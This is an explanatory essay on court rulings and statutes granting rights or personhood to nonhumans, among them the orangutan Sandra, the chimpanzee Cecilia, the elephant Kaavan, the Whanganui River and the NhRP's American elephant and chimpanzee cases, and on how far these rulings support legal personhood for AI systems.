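# Sandra, Cecilia, Kaavan, the Whanganui River and "electronic persons": nonhuman personhood cases in arguments about AI

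## What a legal person is, and why arguments about AI cite these cases

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, duties or both. The most familiar nonhuman example is a company, which can own a building, sign a contract and sue in its own name. In recent years courts and legislatures have decided whether apes, elephants and rivers are legal persons too, and people who argue over legal personhood for AI systems cite these decisions.

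Five events come up often in arguments about AI: Argentine rulings on an orangutan named Sandra and a chimpanzee named Cecilia, a Pakistani judgment about an elephant named Kaavan, a New Zealand statute on the Whanganui River, and a European Parliament resolution that suggested the status of "electronic person" for advanced robots. Writers usually mention them together with the lawsuits of the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), an American organisation that has gone to court on behalf of captive chimpanzees and elephants since 2013. The NhRP was not a party to any of the five.

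### Rights, the word "person", and minds

The jurist John Salmond defined a person as "any being whom the law regards as capable of rights or duties". The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Brief of the Appellant* (2026) quotes this definition near the start of its argument, and the philosopher Jeff Sebo uses much the same one. The definition leaves open whether any new candidate holds a legal right, whether the law calls it a person, and whether it has a mind. People often answer one of these questions and treat the other two as settled.

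Having a mind, holding rights and being called a person by the law don't always go together. A company holds rights and the law calls it a person, but it has no mind. In 1789 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court issued a writ on behalf of Betsey, an enslaved woman, who obviously had a mind but had few or no enforceable rights under the law at the time. In January 2025 a Buenos Aires judge held that some rescued canaries were "subjects of rights", the Argentine term for holders of at least one right, as opposed to things that somebody owns. According to Davis, in *Mountain in New Zealand, canaries in Argentina recognized as rights-holders*, the judge thought this might affect who should have custody of the birds.

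*Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice*, a 2025 article in Reason, describes an odder case. A federal court in Cincinnati accepted the hippopotamuses descended from Pablo Escobar's private herd as "interested persons" so that their lawyers could take testimony from two Ohio experts on sterilising wildlife. This gave the hippos one procedural entitlement but did not change their legal status in Colombia or the United States.

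People disagree about whether the first two questions are separate. The Nonhuman Rights Project says they are not, because to be a legal person is to hold at least one enforceable right. A New York appeals court took a stricter view in 2014 and refused to recognize chimpanzees as legal persons because they cannot bear duties. The problem with this reasoning is that infants cannot bear duties either, and the law still gives them rights.

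Other scholars would add a middle category of "quasi-persons" with partial protection. Sebo, in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, doubts that it would help. He argues that quasi-persons would in effect be persons if their rights matched their interests, and nonpersons otherwise. He is tentative about this, and would accept the middle category as a step forward.

### Four terms from procedure

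Most of the animal cases use *habeas corpus*, a court action that challenges the unlawful detention of a person. The judge requires whoever holds the detainee to justify the detention and can order release. Someone else can usually bring the action for a detainee who cannot, which is why it appeals to lawyers acting for animals. Latin America also has the *amparo*, a fast court action to protect constitutional rights other than physical liberty.

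The *operative part* of a ruling is the set of orders at the end, which bind the parties. It is separate from the court's reasons for those orders. An *obiter dictum* is a remark that was not necessary to the court's decision and does not bind later courts. A sentence declaring an animal to be a person may be an order, a reason for one, or an obiter dictum, and people who quote it seldom say which.

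### One right, argued from autonomy

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP)'s *Verified Petition for a Common Law Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2025), filed for five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo, makes a narrow request. It seeks recognition of the elephants' right to bodily liberty "and no other right". If it succeeded, they would move to a sanctuary or return to the wild. The petition is not a complaint about cruelty. Fahey (2026) recalls in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* that in its first cases, the NhRP argued that holding the animals at all was unlawful. It did not allege any breach of the cruelty laws or ask for better conditions.

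The Nonhuman Rights Project bases its argument on the common law, the body of rules that judges make and revise case by case. The group says the common law protects bodily liberty because the law values autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life. It argues that elephants are autonomous too, that like cases should be treated alike, and that species is an arbitrary reason to treat them differently. To show that elephants are autonomous, the group filed sworn declarations from elephant scientists, who report, for instance, that elephants touch and smell the bones of other elephants at length and ignore those of giraffes, rhinos and buffalo.

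One of the decisions the NhRP cites for the value of autonomy, *In re Fiori* (1996), upheld the right of a patient in a persistent vegetative state to refuse treatment, though the patient could not exercise any autonomy. So humans do not seem to need the capacity for autonomy to have this right. The NhRP answers in a footnote that autonomy is sufficient for the right but not necessary. An opponent can reply that something else must then explain why such patients have the right, and that the explanation may simply be that they are human.

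The NhRP's choice to argue from autonomy rather than sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain or pleasure, is relevant to AI. Davis, who leads the group's Pittsburgh and Honolulu cases, points out that it does not ask judges to find that its clients are sentient. Its petition defines autonomy as behaviour that comes from some internal cognitive process and not from reflex. That definition does not mention feeling, and somebody could argue that a software agent meets it. The evidence would be harder to apply to software, because much of the scientists' sworn testimony concerns brain size, cortical neurons and legs that evolved for walking long distances.

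### How the American cases ended

The first clients were two chimpanzees in New York State: Tommy, caged on a used-trailer lot, and Kiko, caged in a cement storefront. The trial courts held that a chimpanzee is not a "person" and that only a person can seek habeas corpus. The appeals courts agreed, a second round of petitions failed, and in 2018 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, declined to take the case. Fahey, then one of its judges, agreed with that result but wrote separately that the lower court's ruling was based only on the chimpanzees' species. His opinion was not binding, but advocates have quoted it ever since.

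The case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, got further, reaching the Court of Appeals, which ruled against her 5–2 in June 2022. The majority did not deny that she was intelligent, but held that intelligence and autonomy do not decide who can use the writ, which protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". It also worried about what a win for Happy would mean for pet owners, service animals and farms. Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented, and Rivera would have opened the writ to any "autonomous being, regardless of species".

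In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo (Smithsonian magazine, *Elephants Aren't People and Can't Sue to Leave a Zoo*). It held that no nonhuman animal can use habeas corpus, "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be". If other courts extend that reasoning beyond animals, evidence of an AI system's intelligence would not help its case either. Christopher Berry, executive director of the Nonhuman Rights Project, asked Reason magazine what would happen under such a rule if people engineered a species more complex than themselves, "either biologically or synthetically".

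In Pittsburgh, Judge Mary McGinley dismissed the elephants' petition on 12 February 2026, before any hearing on the evidence. She first interpreted the word "person" in the habeas statute, using Pennsylvania's rules of statutory interpretation and two dictionaries, and concluded that it does not include elephants. She called this finding "fatal to the petition" and thought any change was best left to the state legislature.

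The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) says McGinley took the questions in the wrong order. It argues that a court should assume for the moment that the elephants might have the right, hear the evidence, and then decide. On this view, if the elephants do have the right, they are persons for the purposes of the writ, and the court doesn't need a dictionary definition of "person". Whether rights or personhood come first therefore matters in practice, because a court that starts with personhood, as McGinley did, can avoid hearing evidence about the elephants. The NhRP filed its appeal brief in July 2026, and no ruling had been reported as of early December.

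In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal for chimpanzees at a zoo in the state's Upper Peninsula, with one justice, Elizabeth Welch, dissenting. The NhRP's lawyer Jake Davis acknowledged in Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026) that the group has yet to win in any state's highest court. Its next chance is in Hawaii, where the justices heard arguments in a school theatre on 9 November, before some 500 pupils, about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity*). The NhRP asked only for a hearing on whether the elephants can go free. Fahey, now retired, wrote his brief in support of them. The court had not ruled by early December.

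### Who cites the foreign cases, and what for

Having won no such case in the United States, the NhRP cites victories abroad, though these don't bind American judges. Davis writes that in every case it files, the group lists foreign examples to show judges that a right to liberty for an animal is far from "novel, strange, or extreme". His post groups together Sandra, Cecilia, the Islamabad ruling and the Whanganui River. In the Pittsburgh appeal, the NhRP tells the Pennsylvania court that an Argentine judge "recognized Cecilia as a legal person" and granted her habeas corpus. In a footnote, it adds that Pennsylvania's own Supreme Court once looked to Scotland and Canada when it changed the common law.

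These cases are also less independent than they look, so anyone who treats them as courts reaching the same view separately is counting some of the same arguments twice. Davis describes the lawsuits for Sandra and Cecilia as modelled on the NhRP's own. According to Lewis & Clark Law School, whose summary misidentifies Cecilia as an orangutan, the Islamabad High Court then discussed both lawsuits and the NhRP's American cases in its judgment on Kaavan. Davis now presents that judgment as part of a "global transformation".

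Joshua Gellers's *Rights for Robots: Artificial Intelligence, Animal and Environmental Law* (2020) draws on the law and theory of animal rights and the rights of nature to assess the status of robots. Gellers treats the animal and nature cases as a source of methods for thinking about nonhuman claimants, which one can then try on machines.

Sebo argued in 2025 that a realistic chance that insects or some future AI systems are sentient, or matter morally for some other reason, is enough to require some legal protection for their own sakes. He compares this to drunk driving, which is wrong even when the chance of killing someone is one in a thousand. He introduces nonhuman personhood through Tommy, Kiko and Happy, notes that many people resisted those claims for fear of a slippery slope, and then proposes "diving down the slippery slope headfirst". His argument depends on the court cases much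 less than the NhRP's does, because it would stand even if every one of them had been decided the other way.

Sebo also distinguishes several kinds of argument for personhood. An argument can be for rights or duties, concern individuals or collectives, and rest on an entity's own value or its usefulness to others. He argues only for rights for individuals, based on their own value. The cases of Sandra, Cecilia and Kaavan are at least of that kind. A river is closer to a collective, and the European proposal was mostly about who pays when a robot causes damage.

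Press commentary tends to drop such distinctions. A 2026 Quartz piece on AI rights opens with "Corporations are persons. Rivers are persons", then cites Happy, the European Parliament's electronic persons and the Whanganui River. It predicts that because personhood has kept expanding, those who petition for AI "will, over time, win something". Yet of the four examples, only the company and the river are legal persons. Happy lost her case, and the European resolution created no new status. Quartz also reports that the New York court found Happy to lack constitutional rights, but the case concerned a common-law writ.

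Of the five events, three are court cases, one is a statute, and one is a non-binding resolution.

| Event | Date | Body | Type of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandra, orangutan | December 2014 and October 2015 | Argentina's Federal Chamber of Criminal Cassation; a Buenos Aires city court | Court rulings (habeas corpus, then amparo) |
| Cecilia, chimpanzee | November 2016 | Third Court of Guarantees, Mendoza, Argentina | Court ruling (habeas corpus) |
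| "Electronic persons" | February 2017 | European Parliament | Non-binding resolution |
| Whanganui River | March 2017 | New Zealand Parliament | Statute |
| Kaavan, elephant | May 2020 | Islamabad High Court, Pakistan | Court judgment on three petitions |

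## Sandra and Cecilia: what the Argentine courts decided

Sandra, an orangutan, had lived in the Buenos Aires zoo for about twenty years when an Argentine group, the Association of Officials and Lawyers for Animal Rights (AFADA), went to court on her behalf in November 2014. Five courts ruled on her case over the next nineteen months. Most retellings quote a declaration from an earlier ruling but leave out the last one, in which an appeal court struck out that declaration.

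### Sandra's case, ruling by ruling

AFADA first filed for habeas corpus, arguing that the zoo was detaining Sandra unlawfully and asking for her transfer to an ape sanctuary in Sorocaba, Brazil. The first judge refused, and on 14 November 2014 two judges of a criminal appeals chamber upheld the refusal in *Orangutana, Sandra Habeas Corpus* (2014). They reasoned, in a single paragraph, that the Civil Code of the time defined a person as anyone with "characteristic signs of humanity" and the capacity to acquire rights and take on obligations. An orangutan did not meet this definition, so the action could not go ahead. Judge McGinley dismissed the Pittsburgh elephants' petition in much the same way eleven years later.

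AFADA then went to the Federal Chamber of Criminal Cassation, a high court that reviews criminal rulings for errors of law. On 18 December 2014 two of its three judges, Alejandro Slokar and Angela Ledesma, wrote that under a "dynamic rather than a static interpretation of the law" animals are subjects of rights, and that the competent court must therefore protect them. They made the point in one sentence and cited only two books by the jurist Eugenio Raúl Zaffaroni to support it. The third judge, Pedro David, did not join that sentence and agreed only that a city prosecutor was already looking into Sandra's treatment. The court's order sent the case to the Buenos Aires city courts and did not require the zoo to release Sandra.

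The press nonetheless reported that Sandra could go to a sanctuary because a court had recognised her as a "non-human person". In *Translation of Argentine Court Ruling*, Mountain (2014) published an English version of the decision on the NhRP's website and admitted that the group could not yet tell what it meant. The translated decision does not contain the phrase "non-human person". In *De los sujetos no humanos hacia los animales no humanos*, Lora (2018) complained that people still attributed the phrase to the cassation judges.

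The legal scholar Saskia Stucki, in *Toward Hominid and Other Humanoid Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2016), calls the judges' remark a "somewhat obscure" obiter dictum. That seems right, since David reached the same order without it. Still, the remark gave Sandra's lawyers a high court statement to cite.

In March 2015, AFADA and the lawyer Andrés Gil Domínguez cited the cassation ruling in an amparo against the city government and the zoo. Judge Elena Liberatori heard three orangutan specialists from abroad by Skype, over the city's objection, and ruled on 21 October 2015 in *Asociacion de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2015). She saw no legal obstacle to following the cassation judges and concluded that Sandra was a "non-human person" and so a subject of rights. She took the term from a book by the sociologist Valerio Pocar.

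Liberatori added her own reading of Argentina's 1954 anti-cruelty statute, Law 14.346. It punishes anyone who makes an animal the "victim" of cruelty, and she took that word to mean that the law protects animals for themselves and not as property. She also relied on the Civil Code's ban on the abusive use of rights, which limits what an owner may do. She warned against concluding that Sandra had human rights, and quoted the biologist Héctor Ferrari's remark that putting a dress on a dog is also a way of mistreating it. Her examples of animals that already had rights were rather weak. In one, the state paid for the food, housing and health care of fourteen retired customs dogs, which seems more like a benefit than a right that anyone could enforce for the dogs.

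Her operative part had three points:

1. It recognised Sandra as a subject of rights, under the anti-cruelty statute and the rule against abuse of rights.
2. It told two outside experts and the zoo's director to write a binding report on what the city must do for her.
3. It required the city to guarantee her a suitable habitat and the activities she needed to preserve her cognitive abilities.

Liberatori did not order Sandra's release either. Both sides appealed. AFADA wanted Sandra transferred to Brazil or at least given a better enclosure, while the city argued that animals are things which people have a duty to protect. On 14 June 2016, appeal judges Díaz, Schafrik de Núñez and Juan Lima revoked points 1 and 2 of her ruling and upheld point 3 (*Asociación de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales*, 2016).

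The judges struck out the binding report because the city could not know what it had to do if experts would fill in the order later. They gave no separate reason for revoking point 1. They noted that scholars disagree about whether animals are subjects of rights, but said that, whatever one thought about "non-human persons", nobody disputed that the law protected Sandra from cruelty as a being "endowed with sensitivity". They left her status open because it made no difference to the outcome. After June 2016, no order in force recognised her as a subject of rights, though the judges had not declared her a thing.

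The appeal judges let AFADA sue because they considered proper living conditions for an orangutan in a public zoo a "collective good" that any inhabitant of the city could defend. This ground had little to do with Sandra's own rights. They refused the transfer because no expert report recommended it. Two of AFADA's own specialists had urged caution, and an earlier move to a zoo in Córdoba, in 2007, had ended with the zoo separating Sandra from the male she lived with. The city could still move her later if scientists advised it.

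In September 2016 a further order in the same case let AFADA visit Sandra to check that the city was complying. No further appeal on her status seems to have followed. In *Sandra*, Villarino (2021) describes the next steps from inside Liberatori's court team. Two experts recorded how Sandra spent her days and concluded that she needed somewhere she could behave as orangutans normally do. They drew up standards and used them to compare sanctuaries in Brazil, Spain and Florida. University vets then anaesthetised her for a full medical examination and found her fit to fly. The order about her living conditions was enough to secure her transfer, and on 26 September 2019 she left for the Center for Great Apes in Wauchula, Florida.

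### How the 2016 ruling dropped out of the story

Villarino's paper does not mention the revocation. Neither does Davis, who writes for the NhRP that Sandra and Cecilia "were recognized as legal 'persons' and released to sanctuaries". Sandra was recognized in 2015 and moved in 2019, and the revocation came between the two, in June 2016. *La subjetividad jurídica de los animales según la jurisprudencia argentina* (Martínez and Porcelli, 2020) sets out to compare every Argentine ruling on the legal status of animals up to 2018, but its table omits the June 2016 ruling.

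The Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of the 2016 ruling, *Orangutana Sandra-Sentencia de Cámara*, can mislead readers. It reports the refused transfer and the duty of care but omits that the judges revoked Sandra's recognition, and at one point it calls her Cecilia.

Judges have also continued to cite the case. In 2021 an Argentine judge convicted a police officer who had shot a dog named Tita. According to Villarino's paper, the judge traced the recognition of animals as subjects of rights to Sandra. This is not quite an error, because nobody overturned the cassation judges' 2014 statement, and a lawyer can still quote it as a dictum that one of the three judges declined to join.

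### Cecilia: habeas corpus granted

Cecilia's lawyers won the habeas corpus ruling that Sandra's never did. Cecilia was a chimpanzee kept in a cement cage at the zoo in Mendoza, in western Argentina, and had been alone since her last companion died in January 2015. Judge María Alejandra Mauricio's court, the Tercer Juzgado de Garantías, made a surprise inspection and found an empty water dispenser and trees painted on the walls. In the operative part of *Presented by A.F.A.D.A. about the Chimpanzee "Cecilia"* (2016), issued on 3 November, Mauricio granted habeas corpus, declared Cecilia a "non human legal person" and ordered her transfer to Sorocaba. Stucki calls it the first successful habeas corpus action for an animal.

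The words "legal person" come from the certified English translation. Martínez and Porcelli report that in Spanish, Mauricio declared Cecilia a *sujeto de derechos no humano*, a non-human subject of rights. The translator's choice is defensible, since on Salmond's definition anything capable of rights is a person. But the NhRP told the Pennsylvania court that an Argentine judge recognised Cecilia "as a legal person", which is stronger than the original Spanish.

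Mauricio began with everyone's right to a healthy environment under Argentina's constitution. She read this right broadly, as covering natural heritage, cultural heritage and the community's quality of life. Cecilia belonged to the natural heritage as wild fauna, and to the cultural heritage through her relationship with the people of Mendoza. Her wellbeing was therefore a collective good that a judge had to protect. This reasoning is close to that of the appeal judges in Buenos Aires, and it protects a right of the community. One precedent Mauricio cited awarded the people of Tandil compensation for the destruction of a public sculpture group, presumably without treating the sculptures as having rights.

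Mauricio next relied on expert testimony that chimpanzees such as Cecilia reason, are aware of themselves, make tools, mourn, deceive one another and reach the intellectual level of a four-year-old child. She concluded that great apes are legal persons who hold rights but cannot exercise them on their own.

Mauricio then turned to the anti-cruelty statute. She found it incoherent that the Civil Code treats animals as movable property while criminal law punishes cruelty to them. Legislators must have presumed that animals feel, she argued, so animals cannot be things and must be persons. Stucki, who welcomes the judgment, concedes that the step from "not a thing" to "person" is not conclusive by itself. In Sandra's case, the Buenos Aires government had offered a simpler reading of the statute, that it gives people duties but gives animals no rights.

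Mauricio answered the objection that animals cannot exercise rights by saying that newborns and some people with mental illness can't either. Representatives act for them, she argued, and an NGO or a public body could do the same for an ape. The civil-law scholar Guillermo Borda had written that a person is "flesh and bones", someone who is born, suffers, dies, plays, thinks and loves, and he thought this ruled out animals. Mauricio accepted his description but argued that it also fits great apes.

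Mauricio rejected AFADA's claim that Cecilia's detention had been illegal, because the zoo had followed the laws and standards of its time. She still used habeas corpus, because no Argentine statute provided another way to examine an animal's captivity. She adapted the procedure to protect Cecilia's right to conditions suited to her species.

The judgment carries less weight than its wording suggests. Mauricio was a single judge in a first-instance court, and other Argentine judges are free to disagree with her. The province had also dropped its initial objections and its proposal for a different zoo, agreeing at a later hearing that the Brazilian sanctuary was the best option. Before ruling on personhood, Mauricio gave officials six months to arrange the journey. Her order sets a deadline for the transfer "as agreed by the parties". We don't know whether she would have used the same reasoning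 to take an ape from an owner who refused. Cecilia moved to Sorocaba in April 2017.

### A declaration the UN never adopted

Mauricio also relied on the Universal Declaration of Animal Rights, which gives wild animals a right to live free in their natural environment. She described it as a text that UNESCO issued in 1977 and the United Nations approved. The appeal judges in Sandra's case had said much the same a few months earlier.

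Neither UNESCO nor the UN ever adopted the declaration. Animal-protection groups drafted it and proclaimed it in 1978 at a ceremony in UNESCO's Paris headquarters. Mauricio was therefore wrong to claim that great apes' right to live free has express international recognition, though her other grounds do not depend on that claim. According to Davis, the judge in Argentina's 2025 canary case still listed the declaration among his international authorities.

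### Later cases in Argentina and New York

Argentine courts have called more and more animals "subjects of rights." Davis reports rulings for a cougar, for fifty-five dachshunds, and then for fourteen canaries whose owner had dementia and had neglected them. He admits that the prosecutors in the canary case did not seem to need the declaration they asked for.

In December 2018, however, the highest court of the city of Buenos Aires rejected AFADA's habeas corpus action for three chimpanzees, Martín, Sasha and Kangoo, as Martínez and Porcelli recount. The lower chamber had accepted that animals are subjects of rights, but held that habeas corpus protects only human persons. The majority thought AFADA had failed to rebut this. Luis Lozano, one of the majority, added that animals are property under the Civil Code. Alicia Ruiz dissented, complaining that the chamber had never explained why a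 subject of rights should be denied this protection. Her complaint is fair, but the case also shows that a court can call an ape a subject of rights and still leave it in the zoo.

The foreign rulings had no visible effect in New York. The NhRP routinely cites such examples, so the judges in Happy's case presumably knew of some, but they still ruled against her.

### From apes to AI

People who cite Sandra and Cecilia in support of rights for AI usually have something like this in mind:

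1. Courts gave these apes rights because they feel and think.
2. Some AI systems may feel or think, now or in the future.
3. So some AI systems may qualify for rights too.

Premise 1 is doubtful for Sandra. The appeal judges relied on her capacity to feel, but inferred from it a duty to look after her. The premise is much closer to the truth for Cecilia, but the conclusion follows only if feeling and thinking were enough on their own, and Mauricio never said that they were. She also didn't distinguish between the two, citing apes' "metacognitive abilities and emotions" together. This didn't matter for a chimpanzee, which has both, but an AI system might reason well and feel nothing, and she didn't indicate how such a case should be decided.

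Several of her other grounds don't apply to software. She wrote that things are by nature inanimate, unlike living beings. She stressed that great apes share between 94 and 99 per cent of their DNA with humans. An AI system is not flesh and bones, and it is not born and does not die in the sense Borda meant. The anti-cruelty statute covers only animals, so nobody can argue that Argentine legislators have already presumed that machines suffer. The right she recognised, to be born, live, grow and die in the environment proper to one's species, has no obvious equivalent for a program.

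Her environmental argument might extend further, because people could come to value an AI system as part of their cultural heritage. But the system would then be protected, like the Tandil sculptures, for the sake of the people who value it.

Her reply about newborns does carry over to AI. If a being can hold rights without being able to exercise them, then an AI system's inability to exercise rights does not show that it has none. But this gives no positive reason to think the system has rights.

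Kinship also matters as evidence. When a chimpanzee seems to mourn, its shared ancestry with us is a good reason to think that something like grief lies behind the behaviour. A language model trained on human writing can produce the words of grief, but it has no shared ancestry with us to support the same inference. Kinship was part of what made the experts' observations convincing, so a defender of AI rights can't just drop it from Mauricio's list as a prejudice about species.

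Sebo would reply that his argument requires only a realistic chance of sentience, so certainty is the wrong standard. To estimate that chance, he recommends the "marker method", in which researchers identify features associated with sentience in humans and look for them in other beings. Finding a marker should raise our confidence that a being is sentient, though it proves nothing by itself. On this approach, flesh and kinship would count as evidence of sentience, and their absence would lower the odds that an AI system is sentient without ruling it out. As for what rights a program would have, Sebo holds that the content of a right depends on its holder's interests, so an AI system would not need the same rights as a chimpanzee or a human.

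I think this argument is better than the one from precedent, but the Argentine rulings do little to support it. Mauricio called it "undeniable" that great apes are sentient, and so never had to decide how the law should treat a being whose sentience is uncertain. Sebo's example from Britain supports it better. In 2021 Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics found at least a realistic possibility that octopuses, crabs and their relatives are sentient. The next year the government extended its animal sentience law to them without making any of them a legal person.

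## Kaavan and the Whanganui River: rights without personhood, personhood without a mind

In May 2020 the Islamabad High Court held that animals have legal rights, but it did not call any animal a legal person. In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament had made the Whanganui River a legal person without suggesting that it thinks or feels. The river interests people who argue for AI personhood because it seems to show that a legal person needs no mind.

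### An elephant, a bear and stray dogs

Kaavan was a year old when Sri Lanka's government gave him to Pakistan in 1985. He spent the next thirty-five years in a small enclosure at Islamabad's Marghazar Zoo, often in chains, and lived alone after his companion Saheli died in 2012. He swayed and bobbed his head constantly, which visitors took for a performance. Teale and Awan's *Recognising the legal rights of animals in Pakistan* (2020) traces the lawsuit to a campaign that the charity Free the Wild began in 2015. Talks with the government about moving him abroad failed, and a petition reached the High Court in March 2019.

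Chief Justice Athar Minallah decided Kaavan's case together with two others, one about a dancing bear whose teeth had been removed to control it and the other about the killing of stray dogs. His 67-page judgment, *Islamabad Wildlife Management Board Versus Metropolitan Corporation Islamabad* (Minallah, 2020), reports that an expert found 878 animals at the zoo, including malnourished lions and caged birds with nowhere to perch. Much of the judgment concerns which public body should run the zoo. Minallah thought most of the officials cared more about controlling the zoo than about the animals in it.

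### Two grounds for the ruling

Minallah answered "without any hesitation" that animals have legal rights. He reasoned that human rights come from being alive, so animals, which are also alive, have natural rights too. These include a right to surroundings that meet their behavioural, social and physiological needs and a right not to be tortured or needlessly killed. He then used a definition of "legal right" from Black's Law Dictionary that covers natural rights and any right that the law recognises. In his view, Pakistan's Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act, a colonial statute of 1890, already recognised an animal's right not to suffer unnecessarily.

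Minallah supported this with long quotations from the Quran and the sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, in which life is a gift of the Creator. Teale and Awan, one of whom argued the case for the petitioner, consider the religious reasoning crucial to the result. The judgment also cites the Universal Declaration of Animal Rights. Unlike the Argentine judges, Minallah wrote only that it was proclaimed at UNESCO's headquarters.

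It isn't clear whether this argument depends on life or sentience. Minallah called animals sentient, but he also counted plants as a form of life. If life were enough for legal rights, plants would have them, which he presumably did not intend. If sentience is also necessary, then sentience explains what the rights protect, and one could ask why being alive matters as well.

Minallah's second ground was Article 9 of Pakistan's Constitution, which guarantees every person the right to life. Since 1994, the Supreme Court had interpreted that right to cover the conditions of a decent life. Minallah argued that people cannot survive without other species, and that research links cruelty to animals with violent crime. He concluded that mistreating an animal infringes the human right to life. This reasoning protects people, much as the "collective good" did in the Argentine rulings. It is also weak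 in Kaavan's case, since human survival hardly depends on how one captive elephant is kept.

### What the court did not declare

Minallah did not declare Kaavan a legal person anywhere in the judgment. He used phrases like "non-human person" only to describe foreign rulings. Teale and Awan nonetheless write that he recognised "the legal personhood of animals". This would follow from his ruling if every holder of a right is a legal person, as the NhRP maintains, but he did not draw that conclusion.

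Minallah also had no need to declare Kaavan a legal person. He pointed out that habeas corpus, on which the American cases had failed, is not the only writ. He relied instead on his power to order public authorities to do what the law requires and to stop doing what it forbids. The petitioner on record was the city's wildlife board, so he didn't have to decide whether an elephant can sue. Lewis & Clark Law School notes that he neither ended animals' status as property nor let them bring cases in their own name. He called the zoo's animals "public property" when discussing the criminal code, though he concluded a few pages later that an animal is not merely property.

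The operative part of the judgment has fifteen points, none of which mentions rights. Minallah declared that the zoo had broken the cruelty and wildlife statutes. He gave the wildlife board thirty days to move Kaavan to a sanctuary and sixty days to move the other animals, and he barred the zoo from taking new animals until a reputable international body had certified it. Most of these orders could have rested on the statutes alone. Teale and Awan acknowledge that the petitioner could have argued the case that way but chose to test whether the law would go further. A later judge could therefore treat the passage on animals' rights as obiter dictum.

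Minallah's use of the NhRP's cases is odd, because the group had lost them. He quoted Judge Fahey's remark that a chimpanzee is "not merely a thing", and noted that the trial judge in Happy's case had sympathised with her but felt bound by precedent. He began his survey by noting a "divergence of opinions", but derived a "consensus" that animals are more than things from these concessions and from rulings in Argentina, India and elsewhere.

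He also got some facts wrong. He wrote that an Argentine court had granted Sandra habeas corpus and freed her, but no court did. He mistook Happy for a male and thought she had passed the mirror self-recognition test during the lawsuit, but she had passed it years earlier.

Happy died at the Bronx Zoo on 26 May 2026. A month later, Minallah (2026) wrote in *Guardians or captors* that her case had strengthened his belief that rights cannot depend on resemblance to humans. He argued that if rights depended on intelligence or autonomy, many people would lose them at some stage of life. Happy's own lawyers had relied on the argument from autonomy, which he rejected.

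### Kaavan's move and the later cases

Kaavan was still in the zoo when the thirty-day deadline passed. Minallah issued three further orders, which the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *After Groundbreaking Animal Rights Ruling* describes as reaffirming that animals have legal rights. In one, dated 27 November 2020, he recorded that Kaavan would leave for Cambodia two days later, thanked the welfare group Four Paws and the singer Cher, and wished the elephant "bon voyage" (Minallah, 2020, *Islamabad Wildlife Management Board Vs Metropolitan Corporation Islamabad*). Kaavan went to a sanctuary in Cambodia, and the zoo closed.

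The ruling does not bind Pakistan's other High Courts, but lawyers soon cited it in them. The American Bar Association describes a 2021 complaint about a television game show that piled rabbits and pigeons on contestants' laps. The channel argued that Kaavan's case covered only captive wild animals. The broadcasting complaints council disagreed and recommended a fine of 500,000 rupees. In 2022 the Lahore High Court relied partly on the ruling when it upheld a ban on hunting waterfowl with electronic decoys, and affirmed that animals have legal rights.

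A petition against private lion-keeping, filed in Lahore in 2021, could go further, because the court suggested that it might consider whether an animal can be an "aggrieved party" and so approach the court directly. Minallah had been able to avoid that question. The Lahore case was still pending when the American Bar Association described it.

The stray dogs waited longer for help than Kaavan did. Minallah had left their treatment to the wildlife board, and the capital adopted a humane policy in 2020, but Zafar's *Islamabad High Court Bans Stray Dog Killing* (2026) reports that the authorities largely ignored it. In 2026 Justice Khadim Hussain Soomro of the same court permanently banned poisoning and shooting strays, and wrote that animals are "not mere chattels". He also ordered the city to catch, neuter, vaccinate and release the dogs, according to Dawn's *IHC bans killing of stray dogs*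 (2026).

Dawn's *‘Big win for Rano’* (2025) reports that the Sindh High Court in Karachi gave a zoo 48 hours to hand over Rano, a distressed brown bear. The following month, the court widened the case to zoos across the province. Dawn's accounts of the dog ruling and the order for Rano do not mention Kaavan. Judges may simply have become more willing to enforce the old rules against cruelty, with or without a theory of animal rights.

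### How the river became a person

The Whanganui runs from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. The Māori tribes, or iwi, who live along it had long protested that the Crown took control of the river in breach of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs. In August 2014 the Crown and Whanganui Iwi signed a deed to settle those claims, and Parliament gave effect to the deed through the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. The Crown apologised, paid NZ$80 million in redress and put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health.

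Section 12 recognises Te Awa Tupua, the river with all its physical and metaphysical elements, as "an indivisible and living whole". Section 13 sets out four values that express its essence, including a saying of the river's people, "I am the River and the River is me". Section 14 makes Te Awa Tupua a legal person with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. An office called Te Pou Tupua must exercise these on its behalf.

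Section 15 requires officials whose decisions affect the river to "recognise and provide for" its status and values under some statutes, and only to "have particular regard to" them under others. Officials must explain in any written decision how they did so. They may treat the river's status as the deciding factor, but they don't have to. Section 16 preserves existing private property rights in the river and leaves rights to water, fish and wildlife as they were, unless the Act expressly provides otherwise.

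Sections 18 and 19 establish Te Pou Tupua as the river's "human face", with a duty to act in its interests. Two people hold the office. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and the Minister for the Environment nominates the other for the Crown. The two sides appoint both jointly, so the government has a say in who speaks for the river but cannot fill the office alone.

The river also owns property. Parliament transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to it, and nobody may sell or mortgage them while they remain part of the bed. The river holds the fund too, and Te Pou Tupua decides how to spend it.

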